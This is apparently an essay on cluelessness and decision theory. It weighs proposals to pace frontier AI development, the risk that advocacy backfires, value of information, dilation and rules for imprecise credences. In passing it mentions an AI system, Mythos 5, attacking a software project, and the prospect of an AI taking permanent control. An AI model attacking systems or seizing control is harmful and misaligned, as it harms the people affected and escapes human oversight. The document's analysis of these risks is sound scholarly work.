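Amodei's argument against a pause, that time helps whoever doesn't slow down, also applies to pacing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has a different objection. He agrees that the present race is a recipe for the worst outcomes but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If the leaders set the pace, they might protect their own position without making anyone safer.

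Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong, a modest slowdown may not be enough, and it could reassure people who ought to stay worried.

Much of what has happened so far fits all these views. According to Karpf, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably to the September proposal. They might have done so because they are worried, or because a common speed limit would suit companies already ahead.

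Another example with invented numbers illustrates the worry about rivals. Suppose the companies that agree to slow down are nine months ahead of those that don't, and they delay their own progress by twelve months. If the other companies develop AI independently, they end up three months ahead. But if they rely heavily on copying the leaders, the slowdown might delay them by eight months too, leaving the leaders still five months ahead.

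A short trial slowdown might not reveal which account is true. Rivals who copy could keep copying what the leaders have already released for a while, so at first they would catch up as quickly as independent ones. The size of the lead would not distinguish the two accounts until there was nothing left to copy, and by then the lead may be gone. Researchers can get other evidence sooner by checking how many of the rivals' best methods first appeared in the leaders' papers or products, and how well the rivals do at things the leaders have kept secret.

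Karpf's objection can also be tested. Amodei wants each company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. If the leading companies delay valuable releases after evaluators report problems, that would be evidence that pacing does more than protect those companies. Karpf's worry would look well founded if they release on schedule whatever the evaluators find. Evidence either way could arrive within a few model releases.

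Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful AI. That objection is much less convincing now, because researchers have since learned a good deal from replaying Mythos 5's attack on a software project. Time to investigate such failures is more useful than it was, though this isn't evidence of how rivals would use the same time.

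### Building a movement of people concerned about AI

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that the letter helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. A movement could help by spreading this knowledge. A company that is worried about AI but thinks its competitors aren't has little reason to propose a slowdown. Once companies know that their competitors are worried too, an agreement becomes easier to reach. Leo Gao of OpenAI, another signatory, wrote that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

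There are two well-known accounts of how a movement could do harm. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) describes a backlash. In his view, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent when worries about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024. They used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks it was clear even then that people would turn against these voices. The other account is that warnings about powerful AI advertise it. People who hear that AI could transform the world may decide to build it or invest in a company that will. This is an attention hazard, a danger from drawing attention to something.

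A movement that will eventually help and one that will eventually backfire can both gain members, donations and signatures in the short run. The two possibilities aren't equally supported, though, because we already know that concern about AI can produce AI companies. Amodei writes that his concern about AI's risks eventually led to the founding of Anthropic, which became one of the leading AI companies. Whether the world is worse off for it depends on how much Anthropic has improved its competitors' conduct, how much it has sped them up, and how soon others would have built similar systems anyway.

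The evidence on a backlash is thinner, because Amodei offers only an impression. More than 1,100 AI company employees signed the July letter, so even if there was a backlash, many people in the industry still expressed concern. A backlash may have had more effect on politicians and the public.

Researchers could test both mechanisms within a few years. Courses and fellowships that introduce people to AI safety sometimes have more applicants than places. Applicants who just got in and those who just missed out should be similar in other ways, so comparing their later careers would show whether the programme sends more people into safety work or into building more powerful AI. To test the backlash, researchers could randomly assign people to see a sober warning, a sensational one or none, and ask them about AI policy a few months later. These studies would measure effects on individuals and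 could miss a movement's effects on laws and companies. Still, the movement's organisers would want to know if most of their recruits were speeding up AI.

### Did early advocacy about AI risk have a reversed sign?

DiGiovanni argues, partly from history, that if people have repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good intervention look bad, they are probably still missing others. One of his examples is early work to raise awareness of AI risk, which seemed clearly good to those who did it but may have encouraged people to found AI companies.

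In the July 2026 session, a participant, Ben West, asked for the clearest example of such a reversal, where a new consideration moved people's estimates from a narrow range on one side of zero to a narrow range on the other. He didn't think early AI advocacy qualified, because he guessed that most people involved had ranges that comfortably included zero. DiGiovanni replied that this standard was too strict. He argued that if a new consideration moves someone from a wide range centred on a positive value to a wide range centred on a negative one, the first verdict was fragile, and that this is evidence that present verdicts are fragile too.

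West also argued that the advocates had known about the danger but misjudged its size. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011, and West remembered someone telling him at a conference in 2015 that MIRI, an early AI safety organisation, was doing more harm than good for this reason. He made the same point about DiGiovanni's best example, that campaigns against eating beef can lead people to eat more small animals, such as chickens, so that more animals suffer. West had come across that problem in an essay from 2007.

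Reassessing a known risk can reverse the sign of an intervention's expected value. Suppose that in 2010 an advocate gave a campaign an 80% chance of being worth +5 and a 20% chance of backfiring, at −10. Its expected value was +2. If the advocate later raised the chance of a backfire to 60%, the expected value would fall to −4, even though the advocate had considered both outcomes from the start. Better forecasting could have prevented that mistake, but it would not have helped if nobody had thought of the backfire.

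DiGiovanni answered that people had only coarse awareness of the danger. In his view, they knew that attention might backfire but gave this too little weight because they hadn't thought through the specific ways it could happen. This is plausible for some cases, and old documents could help to check it. West's description fits better if advocates in 2010 discussed the possibility that worried people would start AI companies and thought it unlikely, while DiGiovanni's fits better if they mentioned only a vague risk of publicity. But DiGiovanni's answer can explain almost any mistake, because people who misjudge a risk have nearly always overlooked some detail. Unless we say in advance how much detail counts as awareness, no example could count against it.

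West added that, in his experience, discussions among effective altruists in 2026 were mostly the same as in 2016, but more precise. The community had gathered evidence about the considerations it knew, but hadn't found many new ones. He conceded that this might be because its research was poor or because it hadn't yet made its next big discovery. Another participant thought a young movement was the wrong example and suggested gunpowder, whose inventors were searching for eternal life and could hardly have foreseen modern war.

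Neither side showed that early AI advocacy did more harm than good. To show that, they would need to estimate when powerful AI would have arrived without the advocacy, and how carefully its developers would have behaved. The case is good evidence that advocacy can have a large unintended effect, but much weaker evidence that it caused net harm.

### Effects that fade and outcomes that last

A common objection to cluelessness is that most effects fade. If a small change today makes little difference after a century, we can judge it without knowing much about the far future. West said that research on how long historical events matter generally finds weaker effects than one might imagine.

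Suppose a programme produces a measured benefit of 50 units in its first ten years, but may also have an unmeasured side effect that does at most 1 unit of harm a year from then on. If the side effect halves every twenty years, its harm will total at most about 29 units, so the programme is still good overall. If the side effect never fades, its total harm could pass 50 units after fifty years and keep growing. Whether the same ten years of data are enough to tell if the programme is good overall therefore depends on whether its effects fade.

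Many of the effects people worry about in AI may not fade. If an AI system or a small group of people took permanent control, whatever led to this would keep mattering for as long as they stayed in power. DiGiovanni's example of control research concerns such outcomes. So the objection is a good reply to someone worried about the distant effects of an ordinary donation, but a weaker one to someone who thinks the next few decades could permanently set the course of history.

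Lasting outcomes, however, make the problem easier in one respect. Humanity cannot recover from extinction, so whether people survive this century is an unusually good surrogate for whether there will be a long human future. We can try to affect survival without predicting what happens in the year 3000. Marc Moffett, in a reply to DiGiovanni, similarly argues that the later effects of catastrophic and non-catastrophic outcomes are not symmetrical. He thinks that if an action has better effects in the short term, we can sometimes be justified in believing that it will stay better in the long term. This depends on the kind of action, he adds, since different actions have different causal profiles.

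DiGiovanni would reply that a long future isn't necessarily a good one. Some of his scenarios with malevolent humans in charge are worse than an empty future, and he also asks what other civilisations might do with the space that humans left empty. People who are confident that survival would be good on balance can set this aside, but they still have to show that their intervention makes survival more likely. If they value humanity's survival at between 0.2 and 2, and extinction at 0, an intervention that cuts the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth between +0.002 and +0.02. Its value is uncertain by a factor of ten, but its sign is clear. If the intervention might instead raise the chance of extinction by half a point, the range runs from −0.01 to +0.02, and the sign is no longer clear.

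For someone with these values, whether an intervention does good or harm depends on the next few years rather than the far future. It depends on whether companies cancel out the safety gains from research by taking more risks, how much rivals rely on copying, and what a movement's recruits go on to do. People can investigate these questions while there is still time to change course.

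## Is information worth gathering if it cannot separate the hypotheses?

Finding out how much rivals copy, or what a movement's recruits go on to do, takes time and money. Decision theorists value an inquiry by how much its result could improve someone's choice. By that standard, Ruth and Karl's near-term trial is worth nothing, because it has the same chance of success under H-plus and H-minus. They could wait or look for another kind of evidence, but philosophers disagree about whether doing so is clearly a good idea.

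### The value-of-information formula

The value of information (VOI) is how much better someone can expect a decision to turn out if they learn something before making it. For an inquiry with possible results e and a choice between actions a,

VOI = Σ P(e) × max E[U(a) | e] − max E[U(a)]

where U is how good an action's outcome is, E is the probability-weighted average, and each "max" picks the best action. The first term is the expected value of seeing the result and then choosing. The second is the expected value of choosing straight away.

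Suppose someone gives H-plus a probability of 0.6. Intervening is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2, and doing nothing is worth 0. The trial succeeds with probability 0.8 under both hypotheses, so either result leaves the probability of H-plus at 0.6 and the value of intervening at +2. The VOI is 2 − 2 = 0, however many such trials are run.

Now consider a different trial, which succeeds with probability 0.8 if H-plus is true and 0.4 if H-minus is true.

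| Result | Chance of this result | H-plus afterwards | Value of intervening | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 64% | 75% | +5 | Intervene |
| Failure | 36% | 33% | −3.3 | Do nothing |

Someone who runs this trial first can expect 0.64 × 5 + 0.36 × 0 = 3.2, so the trial is worth 3.2 − 2 = 1.2. The whole gain comes from failures, which stop the person from acting when intervening would probably do harm. A result that arrives after they have made an irreversible choice is worth nothing.

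The trial's value also depends on a person's starting probability. Karl gives H-plus 30%, so without a trial he does nothing. A success would raise his probability to 46%, at which intervening is still worth −0.8, so he would do nothing either way and the trial is worth 0 to him. It is worth 0.4 to Ruth, who starts at 70%. Only people who start between 33% and 75% gain anything, and the gain is largest, at 2, for those who start at exactly 50%.

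But Karl would gain from running the trial twice. Two successes would raise his probability to 63%, and the chance of changing his mind this way makes the pair of trials worth 0.8 to him. Anyone who valued the trials one at a time would wrongly conclude that he should ignore them.

This measure differs from the one forecasters used to score cruxes, which was how far an answer would move a forecast. A change in someone's forecast, however large, has no value here if they would make the same choice anyway, but even a small change can be valuable if they are close to choosing differently.

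Evidence that can't separate the hypotheses may still be useful if it shows whether the intervention will work. Suppose the intervention costs 1 to carry out and works only if the trial succeeds, and the far-future result is 0 if it doesn't work. At a probability of 0.6, a working intervention has an expected far-future value of 2, so intervening without a trial is worth 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6. Running the trial first, with its 80% chance of success, raises this to 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 0.8, because the intervention isn't carried out if the trial fails. The trial is therefore worth 0.2, though it provides no evidence about whether a working intervention would do good.

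### Good's theorem on free information

Information did not have a negative value in any of these examples. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds generally for a person who has precise probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule and maximises expected value. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and the puzzle behind it. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on all the facts about a horse to one based only on the name of its jockey. If a probability is just a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, both probabilities are correct.

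Good's answer was that the better-informed bettor can expect to do at least as well. For each action a and result e, let

f(a, e) = Σ P(H) P(e | H) U(a, H)

where the sum runs over the hypotheses H. This is how much the result e contributes to the expected value of a. The theorem then follows from a simple inequality:

Σₑ maxₐ f(a, e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ f(a, e)

On the left, the person picks the best action for each result, while on the right they pick one action for all results. In the second trial, intervening contributes +3.2 from successes and −1.2 from failures, and doing nothing contributes 0 from each. Picking an action for each result therefore gives 3.2 + 0 = 3.2, while picking one action for both gives at most 3.2 − 1.2 = 2. The two sides are equal if the same action is best whatever the result, as it is for Karl.

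Others had found similar results earlier. Frank Ramsey proved that free knowledge is worth having in expectation in a note unpublished in his lifetime (Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*), and Savage gave his own proof in 1954. Torsell adds a neglected forerunner, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who used a playing card as an example in 1931. A card drawn from a full pack is a face card (a jack, queen or king) with probability 3/13. But the back of this card may be marked, and only a fifth of marked cards are face cards. Suppose a bet costs $17 and pays $78 if the card is a face card. Its expected value is $1 for someone who hasn't looked at the back, and −$1.40 for someone who has seen a mark. Looking is free and may prevent a bad bet.

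Good's theorem applies only if gathering the information involves no fees or side effects and does not change the facts that the decision depends on. The person must also have a single probability for each hypothesis. People who doubt the value of inquiry about the far future have questioned all these conditions.

### The case for waiting and learning

If H-plus and H-minus are equivalent only up to a date T, anyone who can postpone the decision until then will know which is true. For someone at 60%, deciding after T is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 2 for intervening now. If waiting has no other downside, that person should wait when the chance of still being able to intervene after T is more than one in three. Ruth should wait if that chance is above 57%. Karl would do nothing now anyway, so he loses nothing by waiting. Ruth and Karl can therefore agree to wait, although they disagree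 about whether to intervene now.

*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, an entry in a 2026 essay competition on cluelessness, makes a more general case by comparing a policy of committing to action A now with a policy of learning first and then choosing from the same options. People who learn first can still choose A whatever they come to believe, so they will never regard their own choice as worse than A. We can know this without knowing what they will discover. The essay compares relying on their later judgment to trusting a doctor, whose advice is evidence about a treatment even if the patient can't follow the reasoning. This is a reason to learn first, provided that learning doesn't remove options or have large side effects.

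Saving money also keeps options open, because money has many uses and the saver may find a better one later. Inquiry can also produce a new kind of observation, as Foucault's apparatus did for theories of light. For someone who is 60% confident in one hypothesis, learning for certain which is true would be worth 6 − 2 = 4. A research project with a 5% chance of finding a decisive test before the deadline is therefore worth 0.05 × 4 = 0.2.

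Someone could accept the standards for comparing actions in DiGiovanni's unawareness argument and still think a cautious plan, such as saving resources, meets them. DiGiovanni writes that, in that case, people should follow that plan instead of popular interventions that depend on arbitrary guesses. But he doubts that cautious plans are justified either.

### Could learning do more harm than good?

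DiGiovanni is doubtful because inquiry and saving have long-run effects too. Someone who saves for a better opportunity may lead others to save money they would otherwise have spent on an urgent and valuable project. Someone who spends an evening looking for robust interventions, instead of thinking about virtue ethics, may fixate on one and later do something worse than they would have done by default. People who bequeath money to later decision-makers also give them the means to make larger mistakes.

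These examples challenge the two assumptions behind the case for learning, that learning leaves the options intact and has no large side effects. For someone at 60%, the second trial is worth 1.2 before side effects. If the side effects are worth between −1 and +1, the trial is still worth running. If they are worth between −5 and +5, its total value is between −3.8 and +6.2, and its sign is as unclear as that of the intervention it was supposed to clarify.

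*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, another essay by a reader of DiGiovanni's work, replies that learning sometimes goes wrong in every field, yet nobody concludes that a doctor or an engineer is clueless about whether to study. Our future selves will differ from us, but perhaps only a little. The essay also asks whether a machine that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would be clueless about whether to learn. It would be odd if having sufficiently ambitious aims left an agent with no more reason to learn than to act at random.

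The comparison with ordinary fields is persuasive for private study, which usually has small side effects, but less so for inquiry that changes the world as it proceeds. A published study of how to make AI models safer could also help people build more powerful ones, and a trial slowdown affects who is in the lead. So the case for learning is strongest where researchers can keep the inquiry small and reversible. DiGiovanni would reply that even a small change could have large effects, but it is hard to see how any evidence could count against this worry.

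### Does short-run calibration transfer to the far future?

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. If calibration carries over to the far future, practice on questions that will be answered soon could help with questions like Ruth and Karl's. At the online session with Tremlett and DiGiovanni in July 2026, Ben West asked whether people would still be clueless about building an AI safety movement if they had a good theory of movements that shape new technologies.

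DiGiovanni suspected that they would. He thinks enough information and good enough models could in principle test the theory without anyone observing the far future. But he sees no reason to expect near-term calibration to transfer to the far future with the precision needed, even if AI made people much better at forecasting several years ahead. And a theory that didn't rely on calibration would have to describe a "ludicrously complex" web of factors. He thinks advanced AI might manage this, unless some of the necessary information is permanently out of reach, such as facts about worlds with no causal connection to ours. He also guesses that people are becoming slightly less clueless over time, mainly because rapid AI progress puts them in a better position to reason about what will shape the far future.

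Whether weak evidence is better than none depends on how well a forecaster judges the far future when their short-run skill doesn't transfer. Suppose a forecaster picks the better of two actions 70% of the time on short-run questions, and there is a 10% chance that this skill fully transfers to far-future ones. If their judgement is otherwise no better than a coin flip, they will be right 52% of the time overall, so we should follow their advice. But untransferred judgement could be right only 45% of the time, perhaps because people notice considerations that favour their existing plans. The forecaster would then be right 47.5% of the time overall, and we would do better to do the opposite of what they advise.

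The dispute is therefore about whether judgement that lacks skill is merely random or systematically wrong. DiGiovanni accepts that forecasting research is weak positive evidence, but says it is unclear how to weigh it against possible biases in which hypotheses occur to people. To investigate part of the problem, he suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where people have discovered important new considerations at different rates. If a method stays accurate as such discoveries become more frequent, that would be some evidence that it will also work for the far future. If its accuracy falls steadily, we should trust it less for far-future forecasts.

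### The "Learning Trap" simulations

*The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, July 2026) tests some of these claims with simulations that compare agents with precise and imprecise credences in three settings. According to its authorship note, Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the entire essay and designed and ran the simulations. dan.pandori chose this line of criticism from several the model proposed, read the code and reproduced the results.

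In the first setting, an agent chooses 500 times between ten interventions and a safe option worth 0. The ten values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about half of the interventions are harmful. Each time the agent tries one, it gets a noisy measurement of how good that intervention is. The simulation ran 300 times with each of the following agents:

| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value |
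|---|---|---|
| Precise | Draws a plausible value for each intervention from its current beliefs and tries the best one if it beats 0 | about 661 |
| Imprecise, picks freely | Picks at random from the options that its evidence hasn't ruled out | about 670 |
| Imprecise, stays with the safe option | Tries an intervention only if its expected value is positive under every distribution in the set | 0 |

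The difference between the first two is noise, and their order changed when dan.pandori used different random numbers. Both did well, since an agent that knew all ten values from the start would average about 770. The agent that picked freely began with eleven possible options and had narrowed them to one or two by the hundredth choice. The agent that stayed with the safe option never acted, so it never got the information it needed to do so.

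That zero follows from the agent's rule and could have been derived without a simulation. The agent's initial estimates for every intervention ranged from −1.5 to +1.5, so it chose the safe option the first time and every time after. The more informative result is that imprecise credences do almost no harm when an agent is willing to experiment and can see how good the results are.

In the second setting, an agent chooses once, without feedback, between two actions with equal and opposite values and never learns the outcome, much as Ruth and Karl must before T. Over 200,000 decisions, agents that acted on an arbitrary best guess averaged +0.001, with a standard error of 0.002. Flipping a coin did equally well, and abstaining was worth 0. According to the essay, DiGiovanni is right about such cases. However, the agents' guesses in the simulation were unrelated to the truth. If a person's best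 guess is right even 55% of the time, acting on it when the stakes are ±10 is worth +1 on average. Ruth and DiGiovanni would disagree about whether her 70% is such a guess or an arbitrary one.

In the third setting, an agent can stay in a familiar domain worth 1 per step or explore an unfamiliar one. With probability p the new domain is worth 2 per step. Otherwise the agent loses 50 once and returns to the familiar domain after one step. Over T steps, success leaves the agent T better off than staying, and failure leaves it 51 worse off, which is the loss of 50 plus the 1 it would have earned by staying for that step. Exploring is therefore better on average if p is above 51 / (T + 51).

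| Steps available (T) | Exploring is better if p is above | Average gain from exploring if p is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | −42 |
| 50 | 0.51 | −36 |
| 100 | 0.34 | −28 |
| 250 | 0.17 | −6 |
| 500 | 0.09 | +32 |

Suppose the agent can say only that p is between 0.15 and 0.9. With 500 steps, exploring is better at every value in that range, so even an agent with very imprecise credences should prefer it. The essay concludes that we may be able to compare two long-run policies even when we can't compare two single actions.

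DiGiovanni replied to the essay with three objections. First, he had argued that impartial concern for consequences gives people no reason to favour any option, so it doesn't support defaulting to inaction either, and other values can still guide them. Second, becoming aware of some new considerations is different from becoming aware of all those that could change an action's sign. One visit in the simulation reveals everything that matters, but real experience may leave the decisive consideration hidden. Third, we don't know how much time we have. If p is 0.15, exploring is better with 500 steps and worse with 100, so someone who considers both lengths possible and can't weigh them is clueless again.

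In response, dan.pandori conceded that the original work doesn't recommend inaction, but thought that what we learn by acting favours action. dan.pandori saw the remaining disagreement as an empirical one about how clueless we are and how hard it is to become less so, and asked what DiGiovanni could see tomorrow that would convince him that people can know the long-term consequences of their actions. If poor short-run forecasts would support the unawareness argument, good ones should count against it to some extent.

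This last point is sound, since Bayes' rule doesn't allow evidence to count in only one direction. But good forecasts may still count for very little. The simulations make a stronger case for acting where feedback arrives soon and concerns what we care about. For example, they could support a small study of what a movement's recruits go on to do. But no experience before T would help Ruth and Karl choose between H-plus and H-minus, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions about everything before T.

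### When learning makes credences less precise

Free information can even seem to harm people with imprecise credences. Suppose Maya, a friend of Ruth and Karl, can say only that the probability of H-plus is between 30% and 70%. Someone tosses a fair coin where she can't see it and offers her a bet that costs 4 and pays 10 if the coin landed heads. Every probability distribution in the set representing her credences gives heads 50%, so the bet's expected value to her is +1.

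Now an informant who knows the truth about both the coin and H-plus offers to tell her whether they match. They match if the coin landed heads and H-plus is true, or if it landed tails and H-minus is true. If the informant reports a match, the probability of heads becomes whatever the probability of H-plus was, so it could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If the informant reports a mismatch, it becomes whatever the probability of H-minus was, which has the same range. Philosophers call this dilation, because the range widens whichever answer she gets.

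After either report, the bet's expected value ranges from −1 to +3 across the distributions in Maya's set. If she takes only bets with positive expected value under every distribution, she will refuse it. She can foresee this, so she would pay up to 1 not to hear the report, even though paying is not the best choice under any single distribution in her set. Someone who assigns H-plus a probability of exactly 70% would take the bet after a match and refuse it after a mismatch, for an average gain of 1.5, so the report is worth 0.5 to them.

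*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2022), by Bradley and Steele, shows that Good's theorem does not extend to imprecise credences under the plausible existing decision theories. Bradley and Steele favour theories that permit people to avoid free evidence over theories that require them to. Whether free evidence can do harm depends largely on how people treat a sequence of choices. If Maya could commit to taking the bet whatever she heard, the report would do her no harm. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele also consider whether a different way of updating, or a limit on which sets of probabilities are reasonable, would avoid the problem.

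Dilation doesn't make all evidence suspect. If Maya runs the second trial and it fails, intervening is worth between −7.5 and −1.3, so she can be sure it is worse than doing nothing. If the trial succeeds, the range is −0.8 to +6.5 and she still can't tell whether intervening is better. This trial can therefore rule out intervening, whereas the trial with the same chance of success under both hypotheses would leave the range at −4 to +4.

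### What should someone do if no separating evidence can arrive?

Suppose Ruth, Karl and Maya have to decide before T and have no way to distinguish H-plus from H-minus. Several rules would still give them advice, but not the same advice:

| Rule | Advice about the intervention |
|---|---|
| Maximise expected value with your own prior | Ruth should intervene and Karl should not |
| Maximality, with credences from 30% to 70% | Either choice is permissible |
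| Minimax regret | A tie, unless they can intervene on a smaller scale |
| Bracketing | Ignore the far-future effects and decide on the others |

Maximising expected value always gives an answer, and it is a good rule for people whose priors reflect real knowledge. But when the evidence can't distinguish the hypotheses, the answer depends entirely on the prior. Changing the prior from 49% to 51% can reverse the answer, even if there was little reason to choose either number.

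Under maximality, which applies DiGiovanni's standard of comparison, an action is permissible unless some alternative is better under every distribution in the person's set. This avoids arbitrary numbers, but it often permits both options, as it does for Maya. A single distribution can also change the verdict. If an intervention is worth between +0.1 and +10, a person should prefer it to doing nothing, but adding one distribution on which it is worth −0.1 removes that preference.

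Such problems were the subject of the Cluelessness Critiques Competition, which invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. It received 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*), and the judges were Andreas Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni. Magnus Vinding shared second prize for an essay that proposes replacing maximality's yes-or-no verdicts with degrees of preference. One version divides the difference between the midpoints of two actions' ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. By this measure, the intervention worth +0.1 to +10 scores 1.02 against doing nothing, and the outlier lowers its score only to 0.98.

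Clifton liked the idea but doubted that it would guide anyone, because the edges of a person's set of probabilities are "hopelessly fuzzy". For example, an intervention worth between −3 and +5 scores 0.25, but raising the upper end to +20 raises the score to 0.74. Mogensen was unsure what a degree of preference means, since it seems that a person either prefers A to B or doesn't.

#### Minimax regret and bracketing

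Regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best alternative would have. The minimax regret rule is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. If Ruth intervenes and H-minus is true, her regret is 10. If she does nothing and H-plus is true, her regret is also 10. The rule therefore favours neither choice. But if she can intervene at half scale, with half the effect, her regret is at most 5. If success were worth +15 instead of +10, the rule would favour intervening at 60% of full scale, which would limit her regret to 6.

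This rule encourages people to hedge, and it needs no prior. But a far-fetched hypothesis has as much influence as a likely one unless people first decide which hypotheses to take seriously. Clifton said that if he were to develop the graded approach, he would look at a related rule based on regret between pairs of options. However, that rule can rank options in a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

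Bracketing means setting aside the consequences we are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. If the intervention also cures some patients this year, that is a reason to carry it out, and its unclear far-future effects give no reason either way. According to DiGiovanni, people who accept this should arguably favour causes with near-term benefits. The difficulty is how to divide up the consequences. Suppose an action will certainly take 1 from Ann. It will also give 10 to either Bob or Cal and take 2 from the other, but we have no idea which of them will gain. We are clueless about the effect on Bob and about the effect on Cal, but we know that together they gain 8.

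In bottom-up bracketing, we consider each person separately. Only Ann's loss is then clear, so we should not act. In top-down bracketing, we start with the largest group for which the verdict is clear. Here that is all three people, who together gain 7, so we should act. An essay written under the name Impartial Partially shared second prize for defending the bottom-up version, on the grounds that our reasons to help come from individuals and not from totals. DiGiovanni said the essay moved him towards the bottom-up version. But he doubts that the best-motivated forms of bracketing will guide action, because donations for bednets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

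#### Thornley's third and mixed actions

Elliott Thornley argued that people with imprecise credences can still rule out many actions. Suppose a claim X might have almost any probability between 0 and 1. One action saves 100 people if X is true, another saves 100 if X is false, and a third saves one person for certain. Neither gamble beats the certain rescue under every probability distribution, because each might have less than a 1% chance of success. But the certain rescue is not the best of the three under any distribution. Thornley finds it implausible that choosing it could be reasonable on impartial grounds.

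The argument becomes stronger if we can toss a fair coin to choose between the gambles. The coin toss saves 50 people on average whatever the probability of X, so it is better than saving one under every distribution. More generally, under standard assumptions, if an action isn't best on any distribution in a person's set, some random mixture of other actions beats it on all of them. DiGiovanni's conclusion that we are never justified in preferring one action to another on impartial grounds is then false, even by his own standard of comparison.

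A version with two interventions shows how this could help in practice. Suppose one is worth +12 if H-plus is true and −8 if H-minus is true, and the other has these values reversed. If Maya's credence in H-plus ranges from 30% to 70%, each has an expected value between −2 and +6, so she can't say that either is better than doing nothing. But if she tosses a coin to decide between them, the expected value is +2 at every credence in that range. If the effects are proportional to spending, she can also put half her money into each and be certain of +2 without learning anything more about H-plus.

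The argument doesn't help with the original decision, because intervening is best on some of Maya's distributions and doing nothing is best on others. Thornley's rule is to avoid actions that aren't best on any distribution and choose one that is uniquely best on at least one, so it permits either option. One way to follow the rule is to pick a probability and maximise expected value, which Thornley admits is almost where we started.

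The excluded actions may also be difficult to identify in real life. Thornley suggested that giving $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation is one of them, because no amount of reflection would show that $5.00 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A reader pointed out that the three amounts might tie, in which case the $5 gift could still be among the best. Thornley conceded that the test doesn't work and that a sound one would be much harder to apply.

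Clifton called the argument "really neat" but said it had not yet moved him. In his view, being best on one probability distribution is very weak support for an action, because the action may look terrible on another. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one distribution but terrible on another, where the best option is to leave and campaign for a pause. He would not let such weak support override other moral views. He also questioned whether people with imprecise credences have to prefer the coin toss. Once the coin has landed, Thornley's chooser faces a single gamble again and can no longer say that it is better than saving one person for certain.

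The judges withheld an additional prize of up to $50,000 because the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds. Aldred and Tremlett say the prize remains open. The judges' reluctance is only modest evidence for the unawareness argument, since one of them wrote it. Clifton's objection concerns how much weight Thornley's rule should have, not whether the mathematics is right. His complaint about thin support doesn't apply where a mixture of actions does better on every distribution, as it does with Maya's two interventions.
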